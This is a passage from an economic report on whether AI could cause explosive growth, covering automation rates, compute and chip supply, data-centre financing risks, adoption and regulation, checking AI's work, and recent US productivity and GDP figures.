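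Another suggestion is to add digital workers, whose number depends on investment instead of population growth. This would relieve the labour shortage in any task that software can do, such as programming. It would do little for manual work unless the digital workers also sped up the development of robots.

The model leaves out tasks that people and machines might do together, with better machines making the person more productive. If AI tools helped people improve at the remaining tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, the growth equation in the previous section would give 1.5 percentage points more growth, even with no extra automation. The historical accounts suggest that earlier tools did not have this effect, because they leave at most −0.1% a year for all such improvement. But that limit rises to 1.1% if the automation rate is halved, so the evidence against joint production depends on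 the accuracy of ChatGPT's estimates.

### Whether the automation rate can jump

The more basic objection is that past automation may be a poor guide to AI that can learn almost any task. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed an important threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they learned from one task to another. The data could hardly reflect this change because they end between 2017 and 2023, before the new systems had spread through the economy. On this view, σ stops mattering once people are no longer the weak links, and things like energy limit growth instead.

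The blog post predicts that by about 2030, AI will outperform people at whichever physical and social tasks growth requires. It cites how quickly AI has matched people on many cognitive tests, as well as early results in robot dexterity. This is good evidence that office work could be automated faster, but much weaker evidence for physical work, where robots have to be reliable and cheap as well as able to learn, and someone has to build millions of them.

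Jones uses self-driving cars as a counterexample, since they are still spreading more than 20 years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005. But much of that time went into engineering for a single task, so the delay might not recur for every job with a general system. The newsletter Future Economist reports that Jones, at a lecture in Berkeley, acknowledged that technologists had been right about AI's recent progress but said that they might overlook obstacles to using it widely.

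Korinek and colleagues model such a jump in their "extreme" scenario, where AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, nine tenths of it without a human worker. US output grows 15% that year and is 32% larger than it would have been without AI. From their inputs, I calculate that machines would take over about 8% of the remaining human work each year, roughly five times the historical rate. The share of all work done with AI would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years, from 1.4% in mid-2026 to 30%.

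The scenario is an illustration with no probability attached, but it shows that a σ below one does not rule out very fast growth if the automation rate jumps. Almost all the growth comes from automating production, since faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030.

Such a burst might not last. The model covers only cognitive occupations, which employ 62% of American workers, so the tasks left to automate would eventually run out. For growth to keep accelerating after that, robots would have to take over physical work at a similar pace.

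The scenarios also show how hard it is to predict a jump from current data. The modest scenario, in which AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, starts from the same mid-2026 levels of AI capability and adoption as the extreme one. Almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027.

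## The chips, electricity and money that AI needs

Companies would need a huge number of computers for AI to do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, as in that extreme scenario. Copying an AI system costs almost nothing, but running each copy requires chips, buildings to house them, electricity to power them and investors to fund them.

### From chips to workers

Researchers count AI chips in *H100-equivalents*, named after an Nvidia chip that newer ones outperform. By January 2026, companies had bought the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

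An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, the figure Binder assumes for the human brain. If one H100 can therefore run one AI worker, that worker could work all 168 hours of the week, as many as 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. The world's AI chips could then do the work of about 63 million people, or 1.8% of a global labour force of 3.6 billion.

The answer depends heavily on the number of chips needed per worker. Epoch AI's growth model, described in *GATE* (2025), assumes that the hardest tasks need about 30 H100s per worker, in which case the same chips could replace only 2 million people. For the easiest task, recognising written characters, the model's figures imply that a single H100 could do the work of 30 million people. All these numbers are calculated as if every chip ran at its peak speed and did only this work, so the workforce available in practice is smaller.

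At one chip per worker, matching the whole human labour force would take about 860 million H100s. The largest AI data centre Epoch AI lists, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has the equivalent of 700,000 H100s, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts (billion watts) and a capital cost of $35 billion. About 1,200 such centres would be enough. They would cost $43 trillion, roughly 40% of a year's world output, and need about 7% of the power that people now use in all forms. At 30 chips per worker, they would cost 12 years of world output and need more than twice the power that people now use. In that case, AI could not replace most workers until chips or algorithms were far more efficient.

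### What is scarce in late 2026

The stock of AI compute has been growing fast enough to make such numbers less implausible. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and companies installed 2.7 times as much new compute that year as in 2024.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year, with the average chip improving 1.35-fold and chip production rising 1.65-fold. Actual growth has been faster, but part of it may have come from companies moving money and factory capacity from other products to AI, which they cannot do forever.

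Memory chips look like the tightest limit in late 2026. Samsung, one of the three main producers, said in April that the gap between supply and demand for AI memory would widen in 2027, and Techzine's *Quarterly results* put the company's profit margin at a record 72%. Sellers have reasons to exaggerate a shortage, but customers would not pay such high prices if they could easily buy elsewhere. *GATE* cites an estimate that a new chip factory starts production 1.6 to 2.2 years after construction begins, so factories begun now will add little to supply before the second half of 2028.

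Data-centre space is also in short supply. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity. Large sites take years to plan and build. Meta has already committed to leasing two, in Texas and Louisiana, but the leases will not start until 2028 and 2029.

Whether electricity will limit AI is harder to judge. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January that the 15 million H100-equivalents needed over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. That is well under a thousandth of all the power people use, so the world is not short of energy for AI. But getting a gigawatt to one site is difficult because new power stations and grid connections often take several years. If memory production catches up by 2029, power could become the tighter limit.

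The leading AI companies have partly escaped these limits by taking a growing share of the world's chips. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the world's total stock of compute. Once a few companies use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's.

### When spending would outgrow the economy

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the companies' plans for all of 2026 and gets $720–740 billion, compared with about $250 billion in 2024. That is growth of about 70% a year.

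World output was about $110 trillion in 2024. If it has grown 3% a year since then, the four companies are spending 0.6% of it in 2026. Each further year of 70% growth in spending and 3% growth in output multiplies that share by 1.7/1.03, or 1.65. The last column of the table instead uses 37% growth in spending, which would take it to the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely in 2027.

| Share of world output | First year above it, if spending grows 70% a year | If it grows 37% a year |
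|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10% | 2032 | 2036 |
| 27% | 2034 | 2040 |

People and firms around the world save about 27% of output, so in the last row the four companies would use all of the world's savings, leaving nothing for houses, roads or other factories. The dates would be up to about a year earlier if we counted other companies' AI spending, and later if we left out investment unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

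Growth in AI spending must slow within about a decade unless world output starts growing much faster. Better chips would still let compute grow faster than spending. If spending grew only as fast as the economy, at 3% a year, and chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, compute would eventually grow about 40% a year instead of tripling.

Investors would probably stop investing before the world ran out of savings, because they need a return. Suppose that compute loses 30% of its value each year and investors want a 10% annual return. If spending on compute reached 10% of world output after growing 70% a year for several years, the equipment in use would be worth about 17% of world output. To cover the loss in value and the return, it would have to earn about 7% of world output a year, plus the cost of electricity and staff.

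AI companies could earn that much without making the economy much bigger. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and an AI company can be profitable by doing some of their work slightly more cheaply. Such profits could justify a lot of investment for a while.

### GATE and the case for spending 50 times more

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is an attempt to put chips, automation and output in a single model. It works in a loop:

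1. Investment buys compute and pays for research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Multiplying compute by the efficiency of algorithms gives *effective compute*.
2. Some effective compute goes into training. Above a threshold, each tenfold increase in the size of the largest training run lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks, using the model's default values.
3. The remaining compute runs digital workers on those tasks. Together with people and ordinary capital they produce output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

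The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.61 by default. A hypothetical planner who knows how automation will unfold chooses investment to maximize the value of people's consumption over time.

This planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) argue in *AI and explosive growth redux* that if full automation is worth tens of trillions of dollars a year, bringing it forward by even a few years justifies enormous spending in advance. Growth passes 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive at 50% to 70%.

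Fast automation outweighs the low σ, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. With σ at 0.61, automating 8% of the remaining human tasks each year can raise output per worker by up to about 20% a year. This growth depends almost entirely on the second step of the loop, which assumes that more compute keeps automating more tasks at a steady pace.

The model makes it expensive to expand quickly. If companies add a fraction x to the stock of compute in a year, then with the default values each chip costs

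((1 + 2x)^4 − 1)/(8x)

times its normal price. Adding 10% to the stock raises the price by a third. Adding 50% makes each chip 3.75 times as expensive, and adding 100% makes it 10 times as expensive. For ordinary capital, doubling the stock in a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. The planner therefore has a strong reason to start early and spread the expansion over several years.

These penalties look too high for the recent past. Tripling the world's compute in 2025 meant adding 200% to the stock. By this formula, that would have cost 39 times the normal price, or more than $10 trillion. Actual spending was far less, perhaps because chip makers could still switch capacity from other products to AI. The current memory shortage suggests that switching is getting harder, so steep penalties may be more realistic for the next few years.

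Other obstacles slow growth in the model but do not stop it. Potlogea and Ho added three: companies keep only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that automation will never exceed 30% of tasks, and displaced workers cannot move to other tasks. The first barely changed modeled investment in 2025, but adding the second cut it to about 15% of world output. With all three, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

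Epoch AI says these results depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, and it considers the numbers much less reliable than the general pattern. Epoch AI's Potlogea and Ho call the default prediction of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they still think the model is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

That evidence is weak, since the gap between $25 trillion and actual spending could equally mean that the model is wrong. When Epoch AI announced GATE, it acknowledged that the model lets AI replace people at every task without robots or other extra equipment, and gave this as a reason for some unrealistic predictions. If half of all work is physical, much of the gain that justifies the planner's spending would require more than chips. The model also leaves out shortages of training data, which would slow automation, but it ignores any effect of AI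 on technology outside computing too, so it could understate long-run growth.

### Who is lending the money

Until recently, the largest technology companies could pay for data centres out of their profits, but further growth in spending increasingly depends on lenders. Over the 12 months to September 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $62 billion left after their investments, down 70% from a year earlier. In the last three of those months, only Microsoft had any money left.

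Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that the companies building the largest data centres are on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. These companies have also committed to payments that do not count as debt, such as future rents, chip purchases and guarantees for other firms' loans. Google alone has agreed to $924 billion of future purchases. Including such commitments, the total exceeds $4 trillion, according to a Bank of England estimate reported in Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

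The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) warns that this financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so trouble in one market is more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for instance, a chip maker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chip maker's chips. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that circular deals make it hard to tell how much real demand there is.

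The largest US banks are exposed too, with close to $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in financing AI, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026).

The investment may still make sense, because a company that expects AI revenue to grow quickly should borrow to build ahead of it, as GATE's planner does. But lenders need that revenue within a few years, and if useful AI arrives five years late, the companies that built the data centres could go bankrupt. The Bank of England reports that some private lenders are already becoming choosier about which projects they finance.

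### If the investment collapses

Halving the four companies' spending would directly reduce world output by about 0.3%. The indirect damage could be larger, because falling share prices make people poorer and losses make banks lend less. In July, the Bank of England estimated that a sharp fall in AI shares could lower British output by up to 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns*. That would be a serious recession, but economies usually recover from recessions within a few years.

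If spending on AI chips collapsed, AI progress would slow but not reverse. Suppose companies install 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. If spending halved in 2027 while chips kept improving, the stock would still grow by about 16%, whereas it would more than double without the collapse. Researchers could also keep improving algorithms, though with less compute for experiments.

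A bankrupt company's data centres would go to new owners, who could rent out the chips at lower prices, which might help other firms adopt AI. This benefit would not last long, however. Google expects its servers to last six years, and servers and networking equipment account for about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure. Buildings and power connections would remain useful for longer.

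A lasting fall in investment would matter more than a short one. The table shows how long it would take from early 2026 until AI chips could do as much work as the whole human labour force, if algorithms did not improve.

| Growth in AI compute | One H100 per worker | 30 H100s per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold a year, as since 2022 | 3.4 years | 6 years |
| 2.3-fold, if spending grows 70% a year and chips improve 1.35-fold | 5 years | 9 years |
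| 1.4-fold, if spending grows only as fast as the economy | 12 years | 22 years |

Estimates of how many chips AI needs per worker differ by a factor of thirty. While compute is more than tripling each year, that difference shifts the date when there would be enough computing by only about three years. If spending on compute grew no faster than the economy, it would shift the date by about ten years. These dates describe only the supply of computing, and AI may still be unable to do much of the work by then.

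A collapse in investment could also prolong itself. In GATE, most of the spending comes before the benefits, because AI has to reach a certain scale before it can take over many tasks. If investors gave up before then, automation would come later, and the poor returns would seem to justify their decision. Growth could then stay near its old rate for another decade or more, even if enough compute would eventually have accelerated it.

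## Adoption, regulation and the need to check AI's work

Putting AI to work in hospitals, law firms or building companies takes more than buying chips. Firms have to reorganise around it, governments have to allow it, and somebody has to check that its work is right. Delays in these steps would slow growth even if they didn't reduce AI's eventual effect. If AI made the world economy ten times as large in 8 years, growth would be explosive. If the same increase took 25 years, growth would be only about 10% a year, and if it took 50, about 5%.

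### Fifty years from power station to productivity

Thomas Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882. Many factories later replaced their steam engines with one large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when firms gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the building to suit the work. The change required new buildings, new machines, and people who had learned different methods.

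*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found only one lasting change in the pace of US total factor productivity growth in 130 years. It came around 1930, after electricity had spread through industry. Computers did not bring another lasting change, although productivity growth rose for about a decade from the mid-1990s.

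Reorganising can lower productivity at first. Suppose a firm moves 5 of its 100 workers from their usual jobs to training and redesigning how everyone works. Measured output falls by about 5%, because official statistics mostly don't count better organisation as output. If the new methods succeed, output later rises with no visible investment behind it. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, use it to explain why AI has had little effect on productivity so far. They cite an estimate that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of about 80% of American workers, but mostly with extra software or organisational changes.

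AI may spread faster than electricity did because it runs on computers and networks that firms already have. In the Asterisk debate, Besiroglu adds that earlier machines required many costly changes at once. Firms might instead bring in AI that could do everything a person can much as they bring in a new employee. That is a good argument about such AI, but firms mostly use today's AI in other ways.

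### Many users, few changes

Individuals took up generative AI quickly. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that it spread at work as fast as the personal computer had, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported that 54.6% of American adults under 65 used it, up 10 percentage points from a year earlier.

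Firms have been slower to adopt AI. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking* reports Census Bureau figures showing that 21.7% of US businesses used AI in July 2026, up from 17.7% in January. At that pace, four fifths of firms would be using it by late 2033, though new technologies often spread faster once they are common. In the winter survey behind *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), firms had expected AI use to reach 22% within six months, close to the actual figure.

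Other surveys give much higher figures, partly because they count different things. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares an estimate that 18% of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with one that 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The figure for firms is lower partly because most firms are small, and large ones use AI more. Comparisons over time can also mislead, because the U.S. Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had asked only about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

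The depth of use matters more for growth. In the Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with tasks. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half of workers do so on fewer than 3%. In a small-business survey reported in MH&L News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI*, only 6% of the workers who used AI said they used it to automate workflows with little human involvement, and about one in ten respondents had been offered formal training.

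This looks like the early stage of electrification, when factories used new motors to turn their old shafts instead of reorganising. But shallow use could also mean that AI was not yet reliable enough to do more. If so, use could deepen quickly as AI improves, without decades of reorganisation. The survey results are consistent with both explanations.

### Nine objections, judged in 2023

Erdil and Besiroglu treated slow adoption as one of several possible obstacles when they reviewed the case for explosive growth in 2023. They gave three reasons to expect it if AI could replace people at most tasks:

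- **Increasing returns.** Output could buy more workers, who would also find new ideas. With returns to research of about a third, growth would accelerate even if doubling all accumulable inputs raised other output by only 60%.
- **A fast-growing digital workforce.** Even with no new ideas, growth could be explosive if the computing for one digital worker cost $15,000 and people saved 20% of output. If AI needed ten times as much computing, they would have to save everything. These figures ignore depreciation, and if 30% of the machines wore out each year, the required saving rate would double to 40%.
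- **A large one-time gain.** Automating 90% of tasks could make output 100 times as large with an elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, of ½. If that happened within a decade or so, growth would be explosive for a while, even if it later slowed.

They then judged how likely each of nine objections was to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Judged chance that it succeeds | Main reply |
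|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | The gains would make strict rules hard to keep |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | The economy is far from these limits |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | 10–33% | People would have to supervise a large share of tasks |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Agencies would correct such large errors |
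| Ideas become much harder to find | 1–10% | More digital workers raise output anyway |
| Customers prefer people | 1–10% | The preference would have to be very strong and broad |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits production | 1–10% | These limits are even further away |

Erdil and Besiroglu thought explosive growth this century was about as likely as not, given AI that could do nearly all work. If the nine objections were independent, and each had the middle probability in its range, the chance that all nine failed would be only about one in four. Their estimate is higher because they expect that if one objection fails, the others are more likely to fail too. For instance, very capable AI might find ways around several obstacles at once.

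Later work has strengthened the objections that rely on people continuing to do some tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu considered 0.7 a realistic σ for consumers' choices and said values below one third might be implausible. Jones and Tonetti have since used 0.3. If people still did a tenth of all tasks, output could rise about 2,000-fold with a σ of 0.7 but only 27-fold with 0.3.

A smaller gain also makes delay matter more. Besiroglu said in Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI* (2024) that automating 80% or 90% of tasks would be enough if it happened within two or three decades. With σ at 0.3, that automation would have to happen within about 9 to 13 years for growth to average 30% a year. A slower transition could still end in a burst of growth. If people's share of tasks fell steadily from 100% to 10% over 40 years, growth from automation would start at about 3% a year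 and pass 30% only around the final year.

The energy objection also looks somewhat stronger. Erdil and Besiroglu saw room for a thousandfold increase in energy use, but the earlier waste-heat calculation shows that a 67-fold increase would warm the Earth by nearly 2 °C. Even a 67-fold increase would allow about 16 years of 30% annual growth if energy efficiency didn't improve.

AI's rapid improvement at office work weakens the objection that automation will take many decades, but its slower progress at physical work and its shallow adoption still support that objection.

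### How much regulation could hold back

Governments already regulate much of the work that AI might take over. Clancy's examples from the United States include licences for doctors, lawyers, accountants and plumbers, clinical trials for new drugs, and planning permission for buildings. If such rules reserved a quarter of all tasks for people, and σ were 0.3, automation could raise output at most about sevenfold, which would still allow seven or eight years of growth at 30% a year. Rules for particular jobs may therefore do more to shorten a boom than to prevent one, unless they also slow the automation of other tasks.

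New rules for AI also add costs. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* reports a 2026 US Chamber of Commerce survey in which six in ten small businesses worried about the legal costs of differing state privacy and AI laws. The Chamber lobbies for business, so it has a reason to stress such worries. Even so, two thirds of the firms used AI, up eight percentage points in a year.

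A government could also limit AI development directly, for example by restricting training runs above 10^27 operations, a scale Erdil and Besiroglu mention. Such runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. But if better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months, as one of their estimates suggests, developers could reach the same ability with about 10^23 operations ten years later, and enforcing the limit would mean monitoring far more people.

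This objection is weaker against rules on how firms use AI. Somebody might secretly train a powerful system on a few chips, but replacing much of the world's workforce would take hundreds of millions of chips at today's efficiency. Governments could therefore restrict large-scale use long after losing control of training.

Getting other countries to agree is the harder problem. Suppose a country with a fifth of world output let AI do everything and grew 50% a year, while the rest of the world grew 3%. World growth would pass 30% in about five years. Preventing explosive growth for long would therefore require nearly every large economy to restrict AI automation, or the others to deny chips and materials to any that didn't.

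Erdil and Besiroglu compare this to controlling nuclear weapons, which has been imperfect because states badly want them, rather than to regulating nuclear power. They also point to Britain's attempts, from the 1780s to the 1840s, to stop skilled workers and textile machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took out people, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that one country cannot keep a valuable technology from others that want it, but weaker evidence about countries that choose to restrict a technology at home, as several have done with nuclear power.

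Politics could also change as AI spreads. Besiroglu suggests that workers would lose bargaining power as their labour lost value, leaving the owners of AI with more influence over the rules. Clancy replies that this assumes AI has already become powerful, which is part of what they disagree about.

### Whether institutions could keep up

Hammond expects AI to speed up growth considerably but doubts that growth could stay at 30%. He thinks today's institutions could not survive even a fraction of that pace. China managed 10% a year, but it started from a much lower base and copied existing technology. In his view, anyone who forecasts that regulation will fail to hold growth back is implicitly forecasting massive violations of property rights and a change of regime.

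Slow institutions would be a real problem in a fast-growing economy. At 30% growth a year, an economy nearly triples in four years, so if a permit takes four years, the project was planned when the economy was about a third of the size. But institutions have changed before, including during the Industrial Revolution, and governments could use AI to make decisions faster. Hammond's argument is therefore better evidence that explosive growth would be politically disruptive than that it could not happen.

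Hammond also relies on Philippon's finding that TFP rises by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, that means p is zero. If TFP starts at 100 and AI raises the yearly gain from 1 point to 4, growth jumps from 1% to 4%. After 25 years it falls to 2%, because the same 4 points are then added to 200. Constant yearly gains fit the past without acceleration between the rare breaks. However, this pattern does not explain why the gain should stay constant if machines took over research.

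### When checking becomes the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues locate the bottleneck in people's ability to check what AI has done. In their model, a firm can safely give a task to AI only if two conditions hold: AI does it for less than a person's wage, and checking the result costs less than the firm is willing to spend on checking. Better AI lowers the cost of doing the work. The cost of having a person check it is

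c = w·t/E

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long it takes to learn whether the result was right, and E is the expert's experience. Suppose a report takes a person ten hours to write and two hours to check. If AI writes it instantly, the same person can deliver five times as many reports, and no further improvement in AI's speed raises that number.

The difficulty of checking AI's work varies widely between tasks. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how AI found it, and a laboratory can test a predicted protein structure. But a company may not learn for years whether its strategy was sound, and meanwhile AI could produce plans that only look convincing. Automation may also reduce the supply of experts, since people learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations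 most exposed to AI.

AI can check AI's work, but how well this works depends on whether the two systems make the same mistakes. If AI gets 5% of cases wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of the errors, only 0.5% of cases remain wrong. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first system and misses 80% of the errors, 4% remain wrong, and the firm may trust the results more than it should. Firms can reduce this risk by using different systems, testing results against the real world and having people check a sample. AI also doesn't have to be perfect, because people make mistakes that nobody catches too.

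The need to check AI's work is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow automation in medicine or corporate strategy than in programming or mathematics. There is already some sign of the cost of correcting AI's work. In a survey of small businesses reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, 14% said customers now paid them to do this.

Firms may also skip the checking. If they keep the profits from AI but other people bear most of the harm from its errors, they have little reason to pay experts to check its work. Measured output could then grow quickly while hidden damage accumulated, which Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy". Strict liability would make firms check more, which would slow adoption at first but could speed it up later if it led to better checking tools and insurers willing to cover AI's mistakes.

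### A billion little bottlenecks

Clancy doubts that any single obstacle would prevent explosive growth. In the 2023 debate, he expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation together. These would differ by industry and include missing data, licence requirements and crops that take a season to grow. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% and Besiroglu put it at 65%. Both defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for a decade, or about 20% a year, lower than this report's threshold of 30%.

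Time spent waiting can limit how much AI speeds up research. If developing a drug takes three years of thinking and seven years of trials, instant thinking makes the process only about 1.4 times as fast. Besiroglu replies that richer and more capable laboratories could run many trials at once, design them better and replace some with simulations. Engineers could launch dozens of different rockets together instead of waiting to learn from each failure. Clancy considers such replies speculative, and adds that industries without obstacles might shrink as a share of the economy, as in Baumol's cost disease.

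Besiroglu has since co-founded Mechanize with Erdil. The company aims to automate all work, which gives them a stake in the view that explosive growth will come. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, both remain convinced that it will, although their timelines run to 2045 or later.

How long bottlenecks delay automation depends on whether people can work on them at the same time. Ten obstacles that each take three years to remove would delay automation by three years if firms and governments tackled them together, but by 30 years if each became visible only after the previous one was removed. Clancy suspects that solving old problems will keep revealing new ones. This partly happened with electrification, because factory owners had little reason to rethink their buildings until they had motors small enough to put on every machine.

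## What productivity and output figures show so far

US output per hour has grown faster in the 2020s than in the 2010s. But the faster growth began before generative AI had spread, and growth has not kept accelerating since.

### One strong quarter in an ordinary year

US GDP grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter of 2026, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). The economy grew about 1.1% in those three months, which would compound to 4.3% if it continued for a year. Annual rates in the previous three quarters were 0.2%, 2.1% and 2.2%, so growth over the four quarters was about 2.2%. That is close to the average of about 2% over the past two decades, and below the 3.1% average since 1947 given in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026).

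*Labour productivity* is output per hour worked. The table shows Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for businesses outside farming, as reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) and Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026).

| Period | Growth in US labour productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
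| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth was fastest in 2024 and has since slowed while AI use has risen. The latest figure predates an upward revision to GDP, which will probably add 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points to it.

Revisions to official statistics matter because AI's effect on growth may be no larger than the revisions themselves. In March, the US labour statistics agency lowered its count of hours worked, which raised estimated productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year with no change in output (BLS, 2026). Estimated third-quarter GDP growth was also revised, from 3.4% to 4.3%. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the increase largely to new estimates of software prices.

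Growth has not jumped in Europe or China either. The euro area grew about 1.5% in 2025, and China officially grew about 5%, half its average pace in the 2000s. Capital Economics attributes more than half of China's growth in the second quarter of 2026 directly or indirectly to AI-related activity. If that is right, AI is making up for weakness elsewhere in the economy.

### Spending on data centres

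AI can raise GDP through spending on data centres or by making its users more productive. The spending counts towards GDP immediately, even if the computers never prove useful.

Imports complicate the calculation, because GDP includes only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys a $3 million server rack from Mexico, investment and imports both rise by $3 million and cancel out. Spending also adds to growth only while it is rising. Suppose a country spends 2% of GDP on data centres, half of it on imports. If this spending grows 50% in a year, it adds about half a percentage point to growth. If it then stays at the new level, it adds nothing.

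Official statistics have no category for AI, so economists have to choose which spending to count. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) uses investment in information technology and software in 2025, minus imports of technology equipment. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) adds data-centre buildings and power plants in its figures for early 2026. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* (Knightley, 2026) uses a narrower measure that excludes items such as medical instruments and photocopiers. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) compares investment in computers and software with imports of computers and chips in the latest quarter.

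| Period | Points added to US growth, net of imports | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| First three quarters of 2025 | 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2 | about 20% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.73 | 35% |
| Year to the second quarter of 2026 | not given | 36% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about zero | about zero |

The 0.73 figure comes from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026), which also reports that net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points that quarter. In the third quarter, AI equipment imports subtracted about 1.5 points, according to an estimate in Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026). Part of that surge came from companies buying early to avoid a tariff on solar and silicon products that took effect in December. Equipment still in a warehouse counts as inventory, so the figure of about zero may be too low.

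Some claims about 2025 were much more dramatic. Gizmodo (2026) contrasts economist Jason Furman's finding that technology investment accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year with the Goldman Sachs chief economist's estimate that AI investment contributed "basically zero" over the year. Most of this gap comes from imports. Percentages of growth are also misleading when growth is low. In January 2026, official figures showed that the economy had shrunk at a 0.6% rate in early 2025, so total growth in the first half was small. The latest figures show a 0.1% rise in early 2025 instead.

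Knightley's estimate of about a third of growth, or roughly 0.7 points, looks reasonable for the year to mid-2026. Growth would not necessarily have been 0.7 points lower without AI, however. National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes businesses that cannot find construction workers because data centres employ them, and investment in other buildings has been falling since early 2025. On the other hand, Knightley estimates that rising share prices have led households to spend an extra $144 billion a year, or about 0.44% of GDP. That calculation overstates AI's effect because it attributes the entire rise in household financial wealth since 2022 to AI.

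Data centres also add to GDP once they sell their services. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. The rent would cover the rack's cost within a year, and yearly sales would soon be as large as the investment. But the rental figures assume advertised prices and a rack that is never idle, and large customers negotiate discounts. Sales to other businesses don't raise GDP directly. If a car maker pays for AI, GDP rises only if the car maker produces more, or produces the same amount with fewer other purchases.

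### How much more productive users have become

Productivity growth has risen from 1.5% to 2.2% a year, which could be an effect of AI. Syverson (2026) points out that the rise began when AI investment was still tiny and unusually many Americans were changing jobs and starting businesses after the pandemic, but adds that AI may be contributing by now. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, they judge AI's effect on national productivity to be small so far.

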